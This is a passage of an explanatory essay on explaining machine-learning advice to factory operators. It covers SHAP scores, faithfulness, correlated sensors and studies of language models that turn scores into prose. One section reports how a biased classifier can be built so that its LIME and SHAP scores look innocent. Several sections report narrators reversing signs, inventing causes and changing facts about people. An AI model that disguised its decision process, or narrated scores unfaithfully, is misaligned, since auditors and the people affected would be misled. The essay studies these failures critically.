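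Advice about line speed could come up many times in a shift. Operators in the detergent study wanted to spend as little time as possible with the assistant, so a screen of pros and cons for each small adjustment would be a nuisance. Such a screen seems better suited to choosing a starting speed after a change of product, because operators do this once per run and could spend a minute on it. For small adjustments, a single line of evidence against the advice might be enough, for example that the product foamed at this speed last month. An operator at the pulp mill asked for something similar when he said that the system should perhaps ask a question back or suggest another action.

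### When knowing where to look is enough

Even if a report on the model's features leaves out most of what a decision needs, people can supply what is missing. If the report shows them where in a complicated process to look, they can investigate, think of a remedy and test it. Some power-plant operators valued seeing how much each signal contributed to a model's output, and in a chip factory this kind of information led to large improvements.

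Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, that makes transistor chips in 200 steps. Some chips fail the electrical test at the end. The researchers had data on 1,197 production batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements per batch. Almost none of these measurements had a noticeable straight-line correlation with the yield, the share of chips that pass. The researchers trained a model of many decision trees to predict the yield and calculated SHAP scores for every measurement in every batch. To find which steps mattered most, they averaged the size of each measurement's scores over all batches, ignoring sign, and added up the averages within each step.

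Step 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, and step 166, which etches its surface, ranked highest. For 159 of the 200 steps, the total was negligible. Nobody could directly adjust the measurements in the top two steps, so the scores alone didn't show what to change. The factory's process engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine did the work. The researchers then averaged the scores for each machine. In step 25, one machine had an average of +2.40, while the other two had −13.40 and −11.42. In step 166, the best of four machines had +1.57 and the worst −13.48.

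The factory tested the idea on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips. It divided them into four groups of six and changed only the machines in these two steps. The yields below are on a scale that the company used to hide its real figures, with 0 for the worst batch on record and 100 for the best:

| Machines used | Scaled yield |
|---|---|
| Worst machine in both steps | 38.2 |
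| Best machine in step 25 only | 50.6 |
| Best machine in step 166 only | 85.7 |
| Best machine in both steps | 86.0 |

The headline result is a 21.7 per cent reduction in yield loss in the last group compared with the average of all the earlier batches, which was 82.1 on the same scale. The scaled figures give nearly the same reduction, 21.8 per cent, as the distance from 100 falls from 17.9 to 14.0. The gap between the first and last groups is much larger, at 47.8 points, because it compares the worst machines with the best, while normal production uses a mixture. The comparison between groups is the stronger evidence because the wafers went through all the other steps under the same conditions. The 21.7 per cent figure depends on six wafers from one batch and on older production.

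The scores had ranked step 25 well ahead of step 166, but nearly all the gain in the experiment came from step 166. Senoner and colleagues point out that the scores also reflect how often a bad machine was used, and the bad machines in step 25 had been used more. Experts at the factory suggested that two of the implanting machines shed particles and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers.

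Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another chip with an unexplained low yield. Engineers changed two etching steps, and yield loss was 51.3 per cent lower in July and August 2020 than it had been from February to June. This time there was no comparison group, and the company had picked the chip because its yield was low, so the yield might have recovered somewhat anyway. But the company's usual tools had not pointed to those two steps, which counts in favour of the scores.

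These are good results for feature scores, but the engineers had advantages that a machine operator rarely has. They used patterns from hundreds of batches, while an operator gets a single case. The engineers also had time to discuss possible causes and could test a remedy on a few wafers before changing production. If the detergent factory used its classifier this way, a process engineer might learn that the gap to the record speed matters mainly for two products, and then investigate why.

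### Advice for a grinding machine

A system from July 2026 comes closer to the operator's situation, and its explanations cover more of the five questions than the factory's sentence does. Darm, Alpturk and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde and Weir, a mining equipment maker, built the system for machines that crush ore between two heavy rolls (*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, 2026). Operators set the rolls' pressure and speed.

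The advice comes from an optimiser, a program that searches for the best settings, and there is no classifier. The optimiser relies on a physical model of crushing, adjusted to data, that predicts two results for any pair of settings: how many tonnes per hour get through, and how fine the product is. It looks for the pressure and speed that make this total, the loss, as small as possible:

L = w₁ × (predicted throughput − target)² + w₂ × (predicted fineness − target)²

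The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each target counts. The best settings change when the operator changes a target or when the incoming ore is different. The explanation has to account for such changes, for example why the best pressure is 122 bar today when it was 125 bar before.

Darm and colleagues first calculate how sensitive the best settings are to each input. At the best settings, the loss is at the bottom of a valley, where its slope is zero. A small change in an input shifts the valley, and the program calculates how far the settings have to move to reach the bottom again:

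∂p*/∂s = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂p∂s

Here p* stands for the best settings and s for the inputs. H describes how steeply the valley curves, and the last term is how much a change in the inputs tilts its floor. The program averages this sensitivity along the path from the old situation to the new one, then multiplies it by the change in each input to get that input's score, in bar or in per cent of speed. This technique is called GradientSHAP and is related to the Shapley calculation described earlier.

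The shortcut, GradientSHAP, took about 8 seconds, while KernelSHAP, which has to run the optimiser repeatedly, took 363 seconds for a precise result. Over 72 pairs of situations, the two methods' results had correlations above 0.99 for every single-number input except the "product target", which the researchers describe as independent of pressure. Unless "product target" means the throughput, that description is hard to reconcile with their sample explanation, which attributes most of the change in pressure to the target for the product's fineness.

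GPT-5 then turns the scores into prose. Its prompt contains the scores and some background on the machine's physics, while the recommended settings come directly from the optimiser. The researchers altered the figures in the sample for confidentiality. In it, the operator has lowered the throughput target from 280 to 270 tonnes per hour and allowed the product to be 10 micrometres coarser. The incoming ore is also a little coarser. The optimiser recommends 3 bar less pressure and a roll speed of 87 per cent of the maximum instead of 88.

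The explanation begins with a one-sentence summary: the system recommends reducing both pressure and speed, even though the ore is coarser, because the operator wants less throughput and a slightly coarser product. It then attributes about 3.5 bar less pressure to the coarser product and about 0.5 bar more to the coarser ore, for a net reduction of 3 bar, and attributes the slower rolls to the lower throughput target. It ends by describing both changes as small, stable and well within operating limits.

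An operator learns from the grinding explanation exactly which settings to change, by how much, and what results to expect, in this case 270 tonnes per hour and the coarser product. The explanation also includes a factor that worked in the opposite direction, the coarser ore. Its reasons are causal if the physical model is right, because that model predicts how pressure affects rock. The model could presumably also predict what would happen if the operator left the pressure at 125 bar. The detergent classifier has no such model behind it, and no narrator could derive one from its scores. But the grinding explanation, like the factory's sentence, leaves out uncertainty and missing data. If worn rolls crushed less well than the physical model assumes, the operator would not learn this from the text.

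Darm and colleagues showed early versions of the explanations to two process engineers and a specialist in these machines. None of the three is listed as an operator, although the paper's conclusion mentions feedback from plant operators. The experts found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they kept skipping the detailed breakdown to find the recommendation, so the researchers moved the summary to the top. The researchers also removed the raw SHAP values, which meant little to people who did not know the method. The experts preferred percentages and round numbers, such as "73% of max speed" and "165 bar" instead of 166.8.

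This feedback was informal, and a proper user study is still to come. The changes make the text quicker to use, which helps someone working at a noisy machine. But a reader who looks for the recommendation first may stop there and miss the half bar that the coarser ore added, which appears further down and is the only figure in the sample that counts against lowering the pressure.

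## Do feature scores show what drove the model?

An operator cannot see whether the canister's weight influenced the forest's prediction, and the feature scores meant to show this can mislead even when the software calculates them correctly.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The factory's sentence is plausible, since any operator can imagine why spare weight would leave room for more speed. It is faithful only if it reflects how the forest actually reached its output.

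Asking operators whether an explanation makes sense measures only how plausible they find it. Anyone who could judge whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would hardly need the explanation. Operators' knowledge of the line can even mislead them here. They might approve of an explanation that cites foam when the classifier has no data on foam, and reject a correct report that the classifier relied on the time of day.

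Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but would have nothing to do with how the model works. The equivalent on the filling line would be a phone that shows weight and speed beside good advice and the shift number beside bad advice. So a test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model, regardless of what operators think of the explanation.

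### Two sensors that measure the same thing

The best-known problem with Shapley values arises when features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ is a copy of x₁. Suppose both are 1. The output is then 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two inputs' scores must add up to the difference of 0.5.

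The result depends on what "x₁ is unknown" means. The conditional version of Shapley values uses only past cases that fit what is known. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must have been 1 too, so the expected output is 1. The marginal version fills in x₁ from all past cases, whatever x₂ is, which gives an expected output of 0.5.

| Known | Conditional version | Marginal version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
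| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to an input that the model never uses. *Null importance* (2026) confirms that a feature with no effect on the model can get a nonzero conditional score through correlation alone, but its score is zero if the calculation sets the features by intervention, as the marginal version does.

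Suppose the filling line has a scale under the filler and the weight checker after the capper, and the two have always agreed. The classifier uses only the filler's scale. Then the weight checker breaks. Conditional scores credit the weight checker with half of the weight's influence, so the operator may reject advice that the fault did not affect. Marginal scores give the weight checker zero, which shows the operator that the advice does not depend on it.

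*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a separate defect in the marginal version. To calculate the scores, the software feeds the classifier canisters that are heavy on one scale and light on the other, and no such canister exists. This does no harm if the classifier uses only one scale. But a forest that uses both has never been trained on such a case, so its output depends on where the thresholds happened to fall, and that arbitrary output affects the scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, go further and prove that when two features are always equal, two functions can agree on every case that occurs and still get different marginal scores, because they differ on the impossible cases.

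Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal scores are better for loan applicants who want to know what drove the bank's model, while conditional scores may be better for biologists who want to discover which genes matter. By the same reasoning, an operator with a broken sensor needs the marginal version, while a process engineer investigating the production line might prefer the conditional one.

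A random forest will usually use both scales, because the features available at each question are chosen at random and sometimes include only one of the two. Boosted trees are built one after another to correct earlier errors. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), they instead pick one of several correlated features almost arbitrarily, so a new random seed can swap the features' ranks with hardly any change in accuracy.

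Even a forest's correct scores can then produce a misleading sentence. Suppose weight has a total score of 0.20, split equally between two scales, while the speed gap scores 0.12 and the temperature 0.11. A template with two slots would name the speed gap and the temperature but leave out weight, the strongest influence. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also warns that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated features a positive score and the other a negative one, and recommends checking correlations alongside the scores.

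The obvious remedy is to score both scales together as "weight". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately fails even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. With a dozen sensors, an engineer who knows the line could define the groups in an afternoon.

### Compared with what?

Every score measures a difference from a baseline that someone has to choose. In the invented example from the detergent line, the forest's probability of "increase" was 0.80, against an average of 0.30 over past cases. The gap to the record speed scored 0.35 and the weight 0.15. Suppose those past cases covered all the factory's products, and this detergent always comes out about 123 grams over the limit. If the software compares today only with past runs of the same detergent, the average might be 0.45. The weight then scores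 zero because it is the same as in those runs, and the gap accounts for the entire rise of 0.35.

So the scores support the reason about the canister's weight under one baseline but not the other, although the forest and the case are identical. Both sets of scores are correct. An operator probably thinks of how this detergent normally runs, so the second comparison is the useful one. The advice system for grinding machines used the previous situation as its baseline, a natural choice because the operator can remember it.

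People often defend SHAP with Shapley's proof that only one way of dividing a game's winnings meets certain reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that researchers turn a model into a "game" in many ways, with very different results, and that the proof doesn't establish which way is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion about feature scores in general and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. This problem seems manageable for a factory, since the template could include the comparison, as in "compared with the usual run of this product".

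### When methods and models disagree

SHAP and LIME can rank the same features differently for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often run into disagreements. Most of them counted different top features, a different order, or opposite signs as a disagreement, but did not expect the scores to match.

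Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models, including a random forest. Four of the methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Gradients are useless for a random forest because its output is flat between thresholds, so a factory using one would mostly be choosing between LIME and SHAP. The methods disagreed more on credit data with twenty features than on court data with seven. The researchers also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of their answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

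Some of these conflicts are harmless, because the methods measure different things. SHAP measures how far a feature moved the output from the baseline, and LIME estimates how the output changes near the present case. If today's canister has exactly the usual weight, SHAP may give the weight a score near zero while LIME gives it a large one, since a slightly lighter canister would change the output a good deal. Other conflicts arise from how the methods treat combined and correlated features. *GRANITE* (2026) reduces these conflicts by splitting the cases into regions where such effects are small. On a filling line, scoring each product separately might also reduce some of them.

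Feature scores can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of such models across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, at least one of the three features with the largest SHAP scores was different, and in 8 per cent all three were.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports that when tree ensembles, including random forests, were retrained with another random seed, the correlation between the two rankings of the 47 features averaged 0.76 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of the changes in rank were among features that barely mattered, so a sentence that mentions only the top two should be less affected. Different kinds of model also had similar full rankings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, but only because most of the features barely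 mattered in any of them. Their top-five lists were much less alike, with an average overlap of 0.44, roughly what two lists have when they share three features.

If the detergent factory retrained its forest every month, the advice could stay the same while the stated reasons changed. An operator might take the new reasons as a sign that the production line had changed. But each set of scores may still accurately describe the forest it came from, since two forests can reach the same output through different branches.

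### What the impossibility results cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether users can work out from feature scores how a model would respond to a change in its inputs. Suppose a classifier uses only canister weight, and the probability it gives for "increase" is 0.30 on average and 0.45 today. The SHAP score for weight is the difference, 0.15. A second classifier that uses only weight has the same average and the same probability today, so its score is also 0.15. But as canisters get heavier than today's, the probability rises in the first classifier and falls in the second, so a user cannot tell from the score which classifier is in use.

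The theorem extends this to any method whose scores are complete and linear, as SHAP's are. "Complete" means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline average. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For sufficiently flexible models, any test that uses the scores to tell two kinds of behaviour apart satisfies

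specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test is meant to flag models whose output falls as the feature rises. Sensitivity is its chance of flagging such a model, and specificity is its chance of not flagging a model whose output rises. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

These figures are for the worst models in the class, so the theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

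The theorem does not strictly apply to random forests, because it requires models that can represent sloping lines exactly, and a forest's output changes in steps. The experiments did not include forests either. Günther and colleagues deal with trees directly in a version of their paper from 30 November 2026. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone does not. Exact marginal SHAP scores are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even when scores are collected for many cases. The scores for a case depend only on the average output and on cases that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can give every other case in a finite sample its own small region, with any output, without changing the scores.

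The scores become informative if tree depth has a known limit. Engineers can set such a limit, and every real forest is finite anyway. But a score counts as informative if it rules out even a single pattern, and hundreds of trees together can produce a far more intricate function than one tree can. The operator also doesn't see the limit on the phone. For the detergent line, this means only that a score alone doesn't show that a heavier canister would strengthen the case for "increase". The scores aren't necessarily noise. Günther and colleagues themselves consider them useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and the engineers at the chip factory used them in much this way.

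These results would probably not surprise Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is shorter than the model, so it has to leave something out, and a determined researcher will always find a case where the omission matters. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model or range of cases. For a factory, that would mean testing the scores on its own forest and products.

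### Scores that look innocent

All these problems can arise when everyone acts in good faith. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone with bad intentions can also build a classifier whose decisions are heavily biased by race but whose LIME and SHAP scores look harmless.

An ordinary forest trained on line data will not do this by accident, and it is hard to see why anyone would disguise advice about the speed of a detergent line. The result matters more when the buyer and the maker of a model have different interests. For example, if a works council wanted to know whether a vendor's system for rating workers used their age, innocent-looking scores from the vendor would not be enough to tell.

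### Exact scores and readable models

Some of these worries apply less to forests, because TreeSHAP calculates their scores exactly. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and found no variation in the scores. Exact calculation removes sampling noise, but the choices about baselines and correlated features remain.

TreeSHAP has a "path-dependent" version that needs no set of past cases for comparison. When a question in the tree concerns an unknown feature, the program follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way, so the scores depend on how the tree arranges its questions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives an example of two trees that compute the same function but get different scores. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the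 same feature gets a positive score in one tree and a negative score in another that computes the same function. This is a clear failure of faithfulness, which a factory can avoid by using the marginal version with a stated baseline.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a more radical solution for high-stakes decisions, which was to use models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones. This is realistic with a dozen sensor features. A single decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions per case has no more than eight endings, and the path to an ending is the explanation, for example "over 50 grams, and more than 10 TAKT below the record, so increase". Another option is an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. An engineer can plot all twelve curves, and each feature's marginal SHAP score is its curve's height today minus the curve's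 average height.

An interpretable model may be less accurate. A small tree is less reliable than a forest, and an additive model cannot represent combinations, such as weight mattering more when the line is slow. The loss of accuracy on the detergent line is unknown, but the factory could measure it by training all three models on the same records. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. This is easy for a tree with three questions. But if the tree happens to use the filler's scale, a reader could still wrongly conclude that the weight checker's readings are unrelated to how fast the line can run.

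### Changing an input and watching the output

The most direct way to test a claim about a model is to run the model again. If the sentence gives the canister's weight as a reason, the software can replace the 123 grams with the usual weight, keep the other features the same, and check whether the forest still outputs "increase". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying. They calculate that for ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 per cent of the models that respond to small changes, with no false alarms. Their guarantee assumes that the output cannot change too abruptly, but a forest's output jumps at its thresholds. When only one feature varies, however, the output is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so a program can cover every case by trying one value in each interval.

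If two scales feed the forest and the software changes only one, the other still reads "heavy" and may keep the output the same, so the software has to change linked sensors together. The output may also stay the same because the weight and the speed gap were each enough for "increase". Changing either one alone then has no effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither feature mattered.

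*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, May 2026) builds this test into a system called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation using SHAP and other tools, then splits the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests, such as rerunning the explained model on an edited input. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and does not present untested ones as established.

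The main trial used game-playing models in Crafter, an open-world survival game. To grade an explanation, a language model derived five predictions from it about what the player would do in an altered situation, and the researchers ran the player to see. The score is the share of correct predictions:

| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Same system without the tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
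| Same system, told to reflect on its draft instead | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The untested explanations were the most fluent but nearly the least faithful. Having the language model reconsider its own draft barely helped, so the improvement came from running the model being explained. Even so, more than half of the predictions made from FAX's explanations were wrong.

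Crafter is very different from a filling line, but Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on classifiers for diabetes, credit and repeat offending, whose inputs are much closer to a dozen sensor features. The task was to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's probability, so guessing would score 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, and the same system without the tests scored 0.71. A language model that used no explanation tools scored 0.74, presumably because it had already learned, for example, that high glucose goes with diabetes. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, FAX scored about the same, at 0.71.

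So the evidence that testing improves explanations is strong for complicated game-playing programs and close to nil for small tables of data. The tests may have added little on the tables because the language model was already familiar with those datasets, and it is unlikely to know as much about how a particular detergent foams. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests. A factory that uses a fixed template could run such tests without a language model. Before filling in the template, its software could rerun the forest with each candidate reason, or each group of linked sensors, set back to its usual value, and print only the reasons that changed the forest's output.

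## Does the text report the feature scores correctly?

Even when the feature scores describe the forest accurately, the text can report them incorrectly. A template repeats its mistakes in every case, so an engineer can find them by reading its wording once. A language model writes a new text each time, so its mistakes can vary from one text to the next.

### Five kinds of mistake

Suppose the detergent classifier has a third feature, the temperature of the detergent, and outputs "increase" with these invented scores:

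| Feature | Value | Score for "increase" |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to record speed | 15 TAKT | +0.35 |
| Canister weight | 123 grams over the limit | +0.15 |
| Detergent temperature | 31 °C | −0.10 |

The text on the phone could misreport them in five ways:

| Mistake | What the operator might read |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "The warm detergent also favours a higher speed." |
| Wrong rank | "The main reason is the heavy canister." |
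| Wrong value | "The last canister was 132 grams over the limit." |
| Driver left out | The gap and the weight, but nothing about temperature |
| Invented cause | "There is little foam today, so the line can run faster." |

The operator might notice the wrong weight, because the scales show the real one. The wrong sign is harder to notice and probably more harmful. Temperature is the only feature that counts against a faster line, and the text presents it as another reason to speed up. Leaving temperature out also makes the advice look more one-sided than it was.

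Software can catch the remark about foam by comparing the text with the list of features, since the classifier has no data on foam. The earlier remark that heavy canisters show the filler has room to run faster is much harder to catch, because the feature and its sign are right and the narrator added only the mechanism.

### Counting the mistakes

In *How good is my story?* (December 2024), Timour Ichmoukhamedov, James Hinns and David Martens worked out a way to count such mistakes automatically. A second language model receives the finished text and a list of the features, but not their scores. For each feature in the text, it writes down the rank and sign that the text implies and any value it states. An ordinary program then compares these with the score table.

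Take this text: "The main reason is that the last canister was 123 grams over the limit. The line is also running 15 TAKT below its record, and the warm detergent favours a higher speed too." The comparison looks like this:

| Feature | Rank (text / table) | Sign (text / table) | Value (text / table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canister weight | 2nd expected, 1st in text | + / + | 123 / 123 |
| Gap to record speed | 1st expected, 2nd in text | + / + | 15 / 15 |
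| Detergent temperature | 3rd in both | + / − | none / 31 |

Rank accuracy is one out of three and sign accuracy is two out of three. Value accuracy is two out of two, because the text doesn't give the temperature. Swapping two features counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy tends to make the text look worse than it is. Leaving a feature out doesn't lower any of the three figures, so omissions need a separate count.

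The researchers tested GPT-4o as the checker. They shuffled the scores before passing them to the narrator, and the checker flagged all 60 of the resulting texts. This was a fairly easy test, since most of the texts probably had several mistakes and the checker only had to find one. The checker also flagged 8 of 60 texts that the researchers had written by hand from correct scores. One of these was a false alarm, but the other seven contained real mistakes or wording too vague to judge, so people don't write these texts perfectly either.

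Invented mechanisms can't be checked against the table, so the researchers tried measuring how unexpected each one is to a language model. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, "Exercise is unhealthy" scores as almost three times as unexpected as "Exercise is healthy". The measure worked well on sentences that the researchers had deliberately made unreasonable. It gave inconsistent results on texts written from false scores, because a narrator that has to justify something odd will usually give a reason that sounds normal.

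### How often narrators get it wrong

In the same tests, Llama 3 70B got 3.8 per cent of the signs wrong, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large each got less than 2 per cent wrong. The researchers then gave the narrators tables with every sign and the order of the features reversed. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B changed about 30 per cent of the reversed signs back to their true direction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 25 per cent, and Mistral Large about 16 per cent. The narrators seem to have replaced statements such as "scoring goals lowered the team's chances of an award" with more sensible ones.

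Here the sensible version happened to be true. But in a forest trained on faulty data, a large gap to the record speed might really count towards advice to slow down. If the narrator replaced this with the sensible version, it would hide the clearest sign of a fault in the classifier.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured newer models in November 2026. Their narrators explained unfavourable decisions about 400 people, such as a refused loan or promotion, and received the three features with the largest scores. The table gives the mistakes in per cent:

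| Narrator | Wrong sign | Wrong rank | Wrong value | Top feature left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 10.3 | 19.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 27.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 23.8 | 27.2 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

The checker was Grok 4.20, from a company that supplied none of the narrators. In a manual check of 100 texts, it had read 94 of them without a mistake.

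In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 14B did this with more than half of all favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3 per cent. On the filling line, the sentence about warm detergent makes the equivalent error by presenting evidence against the advice as evidence for it. A factory that wanted to keep its production data in-house would most likely run the small models on its own computers.

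Some narrators went further when the scores did not support the decision. For a third of the students in one dataset, all three top features pointed towards passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large presented some of these features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that "you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini changed the facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had had few and suggesting that this might show a lack of confidence.

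### Why some people got worse explanations

These mistakes affected women more than men. In the data on employees, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. Twice as many women as men were in this range. As a result, GPT-4o-mini gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

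Van den Bulck and colleagues traced such differences by changing only the stated age or sex in a profile. When they relabelled young employees as older, GPT-4o-mini made about as many sign errors as before. The errors therefore came from the feature values, and hiding age and sex from the narrator would not prevent them. On a filling line, such errors would probably affect some products more than others. If one detergent runs best at a temperature that sounds wrong, its operators could get the same false reason every time, and an average over all products would hardly show it.

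The details that narrators added depended on the labels. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28 per cent of its texts for students in poor health and in 2 per cent of those for healthier students. In nearly half of these mentions, it invented a cause, as in the foam example, by describing health as affecting the outcome although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used it.

The texts Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants, and for 12 per cent of white ones, included the accurate statement that characteristics such as race had played no role. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those with this disclaimer mentioned less than half as many of the applicant's other features. Even an accurate addition can displace more useful information, especially on a phone screen, which has room for far fewer than 250 words.

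### Agents that check and rewrite

A program that finds mistakes in a text can also send it back for correction. Yifan He and David Martens tried this in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (March 2026), using random forests on five datasets and 100 cases. Each text covered the four most important features. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote the first drafts in four separate runs, and the researchers kept the worst run to leave room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked these 100 drafts and found at least one mistake in 30 of them.

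In the simplest design, the checker reports which features have a wrong rank, sign or value, and the narrator revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. A second design adds a critic, a simple program that looks up the right answer and tells the narrator what to change. A third also adds a language model that suggests improvements in style. After two revisions, these numbers of faulty texts were left out of 100:

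| Model in all roles | Checker only | With critic | With critic and style editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama did much better when the critic's feedback included the right answer. Claude and GPT-5 could apparently find it in the score table without this help. The style editor undid most of the gains. For example, it suggested grouping all the favourable factors, which reads better but breaks the order of importance. It sometimes suggested reversing a feature's stated influence to fit common sense.

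Many of the remaining faults came from the checker itself. In one text, ball possession "slightly" helped a football team and shots on goal were a "minor" boost, so it is unclear which was meant to matter more. Claude did well in the simplest design partly because it could replace such words with "the second most impactful factor". The critic's instructions only allowed it to move sentences around.

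The researchers also had all five models read each text and vote. Voting left only one faulty text in Claude's simplest design, but it worsened DeepSeek's results in most designs, probably because weaker models outvoted it.

These figures are somewhat circular, because the narrator revises the text until it passes the checker, and the same checker then produces the final count. The researchers reviewed the texts that the checker still flagged, but not the much larger number it had passed, so the count excludes any mistakes the checker missed. For a sentence with two or three features, a template that sorts them by score would avoid the problem.

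### Fixed rules with a template behind them

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, gives the language model much less freedom. The system, described in November 2026, monitors sensor readings such as the level in a tank. When a reading departs from what is expected, fixed statistical detectors decide whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty, or the value was corrupted on its way to the screen. They can also leave the cause undetermined. A small language model running locally then explains the decision in two or three sentences. Before an operator sees the text, it has to pass six rules:

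- It has the required format.
- It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
- Every number in it occurs in the facts about the incident, allowing for rounding.
- The next check it recommends is on an approved list for that cause.
- No sentence asserts a different cause.
- It has at most 80 words.

If a text breaks any rule, or the model doesn't respond, the operator gets a template instead. In tests on 18 October 2026, four models wrote 1,300 explanations of 260 simulated incidents, with one model running through two software frameworks. Of these, 1,296 passed. The other four all came from Mistral 7B and failed because they lacked a closing bracket, so no text failed because of its content. The rules are still worth having as a guarantee in case someone later installs a different model.

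The rules miss some mistakes. Klymenko rated 50 accepted texts and judged 46 to be faithful. The other four came from Qwen2.5 7B, and included a description of growing noise in a sensor as a constant bias. Klymenko built the system and was the only rater, so someone else might have been stricter.

The rule about numbers checks only that a number appears somewhere in the facts, so a text can pass even if it uses the number for the wrong quantity. Two texts said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, but that was the time between the first alarm and the decision. On the filling line, "15 grams over the limit and 123 TAKT below the record" would pass this rule.

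The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and in those cases every accepted text explained the wrong cause, as the second rule requires. The rules guard against errors the narrator introduces, but not against errors in the facts the system gives it.

### What the checks cost

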